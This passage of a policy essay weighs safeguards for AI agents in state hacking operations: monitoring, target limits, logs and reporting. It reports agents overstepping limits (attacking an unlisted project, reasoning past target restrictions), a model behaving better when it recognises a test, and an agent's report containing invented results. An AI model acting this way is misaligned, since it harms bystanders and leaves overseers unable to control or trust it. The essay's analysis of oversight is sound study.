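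Good workmanship would prevent many crashes and bad persistence changes, but it is less useful against opportunistic action. In the British test, Mythos 5 worked patiently and fairly skilfully on the open-source project; the problem was its choice to attack a stranger. An agent can also write a new tool during an operation, after the quality reviewers have finished.

Herpig instead proposes seven warning signs of irresponsible operations, the last of which is a lack or loss of operational control. Control can fail in the organisation, as when an agency has too much autonomy and too little oversight, or fails to supervise its contractors. Herpig's examples of technical failure include releasing a self-spreading program without a reliable way to stop it and using code from generative AI without thorough review. Intruders can also lose control by entering far more systems than they need or leaving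 usable tools behind.

Many of these would apply to a collection agent that writes its own implants and runs unsupervised on a hundred servers. Herpig counts unintentional loss of control as well as deliberate neglect, which is an advantage over rules that depend on intent. Under the proposal, operators should raise the matter with their superiors while still planning, and victims should respond firmly once they are confident who was responsible.

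Its main weakness is that it doesn't establish how much control is enough. An intelligence service could give its agent a stop button and review the agent's code, and the agent could still crash a mail server. The victim would struggle to tell whether bad luck or careless supervision caused the crash. The warning sign is much easier to apply to a worm that has spread around the world than to one agent on one server.

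Just Security offers the most specific plan for AI. It proposes eight minimum guardrails for any agents that companies use under Trump's August 2026 program against foreign criminals:

1. Test the systems on secure, realistic copies of networks.
2. Have senior officials certify that a system is fit for use and political leaders decide whether its use is appropriate, and give congressional committees the reasons whether or not they approve it.
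3. Monitor it in real time.
4. Give trained operators the means to intervene, restrict it or shut it down.
5. Keep detailed logs that nobody can secretly alter.
6. Limit targets to those where the benefit clearly outweighs the risk.
7. Increase penalties for companies that break their contracts or act negligently or recklessly.
8. Tell Congress when an operation exceeds its limits, and make as much public as possible.

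The plan covers more of the operation than the other two proposals do. Certification would restore some of the advance review that NSPM-11 dropped, and monitoring might catch an opportunistic action before it does harm. Telling Congress about rejected systems as well as approved ones would show whether officials ever refuse to approve one.

But none of the eight guardrails deals specifically with persistence changes or withdrawal. Operators could shut down a well-tested agent on time and leave its altered update settings on the server, where they might cause a fault a month later, and no one would have to warn the owner. The plan applies only to the companies' program, so the NSA could use the same agent without these guardrails. Certification assesses whether an agent is generally fit for use, and it is hard to judge from that whether the agent is fit for use on one old mail server.

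Agents usually act so fast that monitoring them in real time is difficult. If an agent takes one action every ten seconds and a person needs a minute to judge each one, six people would have to work continuously to keep up with it. Software could select the doubtful actions for people to review, but it might miss a harmless-looking query that crashes a fragile system.

### How small risks add up

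A small risk per action adds up over many actions. Suppose each action an agent takes has a 0.1 percent chance of crashing something, and the risks are independent. Over 2,000 actions, the chance of at least one crash is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86 percent, and the average number of crashes is two.

Now suppose 20 copies of the agent divide the work. Each takes the same 100 actions on a different ministry's mail server, making 2,000 actions in all. The servers run identical software, and whether an action crashes a server depends entirely on a fault in that software, so an action that crashes one server crashes all 20.

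The shared fault leaves only 100 separate chances for something to go wrong, so the chance of at least one crash falls to 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5 percent. The average number of crashes is still two, because the rarer accident is so much larger. About nine operations in ten would cause no crashes and the tenth would take down the mail of 20 governments, whereas independent faults would usually leave the service with a few broken servers to deal with.

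This makes a clean record misleading. A service that had run five such campaigns without a crash might count 10,000 safe actions when it had run only 500 separate trials. It would also have little idea how large the first accident might be.

Real operations would fall between these examples, because copies of one agent share its code and mistaken assumptions, while the servers differ in their settings and traffic. The service can reduce the danger from shared faults by sending one copy first, waiting, and stopping the other 19 if the first server crashes. This does not reduce the danger from independent faults, and it helps with a persistence change only if the service waits long enough for the next update to arrive.

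### What each safeguard can do

Safeguards that prevent a crash may do little to stop an agent from deliberately disabling something. The table compares six safeguards across the ways collection can become disruption.

| Safeguard | Crash | Faulty persistence change | Opportunistic action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing on replicas | Finds repeatable faults | Finds conflicts with known updates | Shows some bad choices |
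| Narrow targets | Limits the number of victims | Limits the number of victims | Protects outsiders |
| Tools without disruptive functions | Little effect | Little effect | Removes some options |
| Listed persistence changes | Removes some risky steps | Strongest protection | Forbids some choices |
| Reliable logs | Help with repair | Help with repair | Help with detection |
| Prompt reporting | Shortens the outage | Shortens the outage | Can stop further steps |

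**Testing on replicas** is the most direct protection against crashes. If 20 ministries run the same software, one good test could find a fault that would otherwise disable all their servers. Rare, independent faults are much harder to rule out. If an agent completes 3,000 test actions without a crash, its true crash rate is probably below about 0.1 percent per action. But in the invented example, a 0.1 percent rate gave an 86 percent chance of trouble over 2,000 actions. To be similarly confident that the chance of any crash across those 2,000 actions was below 5 percent, testers would need roughly 117,000 test actions without a crash.

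An agent could run that many tests on a copy fairly easily, but they would be useful only if the copy resembled the target. To build a good copy, the service has to survey the real network, which could expose the operation or cause a crash before testing begins. Testing also takes time, and the owner may fix the flaw before the tests are finished, so a service that always waits for a good copy will miss some intelligence. A newer model may also recognise that the copy is a test and behave better there than on a real server.

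**Narrow targets** are the best protection for bystanders. An order can name a ministry as the target and forbid the agent to enter the systems of the ministry's software suppliers, those of its hosting company's other customers, and any network that controls machinery. The agent may then miss the most valuable information, which could be on a system that nobody knew about. The Dutch temporary act offers a reasonable compromise for some of these cases. Permission to hack an organisation's computer also covers any computer the organisation uses to replace or supplement it, but the service must tell the supervisory committee immediately.

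A list of targets in the agent's instructions is not enough, because the British and American tests showed that a model may misidentify its target or reason its way past a limit. The service could block connections to unlisted addresses with a filter outside the agent's control, which would have prevented the attack on the open-source project. An implant running inside the ministry would need its own limits, because it could reach other machines there without sending traffic through the filter.

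Narrow targets also do nothing for the permitted server. An agent can obey its list perfectly and crash the only machine on it.

**Tools without disruptive functions** make some harmful choices harder. If an implant can read mail but has no command for deleting files, the agent can't use it to delete them. This limit is a small drawback when the service only wants to copy documents. It is a bigger one when the agent needs to restart the server to load an implant, or to disable a security program that is blocking its copying. The service would sometimes have to go without the mail.

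This approach has limits. Havex's survey program could crash servers just by querying them, and an agent with an administrator's password can disrupt a server with the server's own commands, without a destructive implant. The safeguard works properly only if the agent also has an account with limited powers and cannot write and run new code on the target.

Such tools also help if the victim finds them, because a government's claim that it was only spying is more believable when its implant could do little else. Herpig treats a wiping function, or a design that makes one easy to add, as evidence of preparation for an attack.

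**Listed persistence changes** address the danger the eight guardrails leave out. Before the operation, the service would decide exactly how the agent may keep its access. It might allow a new login but forbid changes to running software, settings for updates, alarms or security programs. It would also set an expiry date and test how to undo each change.

This could reduce crashes considerably, because some of an agent's actions are more dangerous than others. Suppose 50 of the 2,000 actions in the invented example are installations and restarts, each with a 4 percent chance of causing a crash, and the rest are harmless. The chance of at least one crash is still about 87 percent. If the list allows only ten of the installations and restarts, the chance falls to about 34 percent.

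Restricting an agent to a list of permitted changes makes its access less durable. An update may remove the permitted login or implant, and the service then loses access to the mail until it breaks in again. A list that is too strict could therefore cause more intrusions, each with its own risks. A permitted change can also become unsafe when the owner alters the system. The Dutch practice of reassessing the risk at each renewal would help, provided that the service checks the server's current state rather than copying the old description.

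**Reliable logs** make repair and honest reporting possible, though they prevent few accidents by themselves. CTIVD reports that the Dutch ministers accepted its 2017 recommendation that the services automatically and continuously record their technical actions while hacking. Separate software should record the commands an agent sends and the responses it receives. The agent's own account is a poor substitute because it can include invented results, as Claude's did during the 2025 espionage campaign.

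Logs make an operation harder to keep secret. Sending them back to the service creates traffic that defenders may notice, and leaving them on the target gives investigators a history of the operation if they find them. The service also has to protect a central archive of its methods. Even a perfect record of commands may not reveal an outage, so the service should also check through an unrelated outside connection whether the ministry is still accepting ordinary mail.

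**Prompt reporting** after that discovery can shorten the outage. The agent would tell its controllers as soon as an important service stopped, and a person outside the operation would decide whether to repair it, withdraw or warn the victim. Unlike the American 48-hour rule, the duty to report should begin with the outage, regardless of intent. Controllers would then find it harder to leave a useful accidental outage in place without admitting that they chose to.

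How much intelligence is lost by reporting an accident depends on who receives the report. Telling the victim will almost certainly end the operation, while telling a supervisor or a cleared committee need not, although controllers may fear that it will. The August 2026 memorandum requires the companies to stop and report to the US government, which could leave the owner of the affected system to search for the fault alone. Harsh penalties may also discourage reporting, so Just Security's proposals for stronger penalties and fuller reports could conflict unless companies that report quickly are treated more leniently than those that hide an accident.

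A service reading a ministry's mail could use all six safeguards and still cause an outage if it is discovered, because the victim may turn off its own systems, as the Agriculture Department did. The ordinary Dutch rule gives a service a reason to consider this beforehand, because the TIB counts the consequences of detection among the technical risks. The temporary act no longer requires a description of these risks for break-ins aimed at Russia or China.
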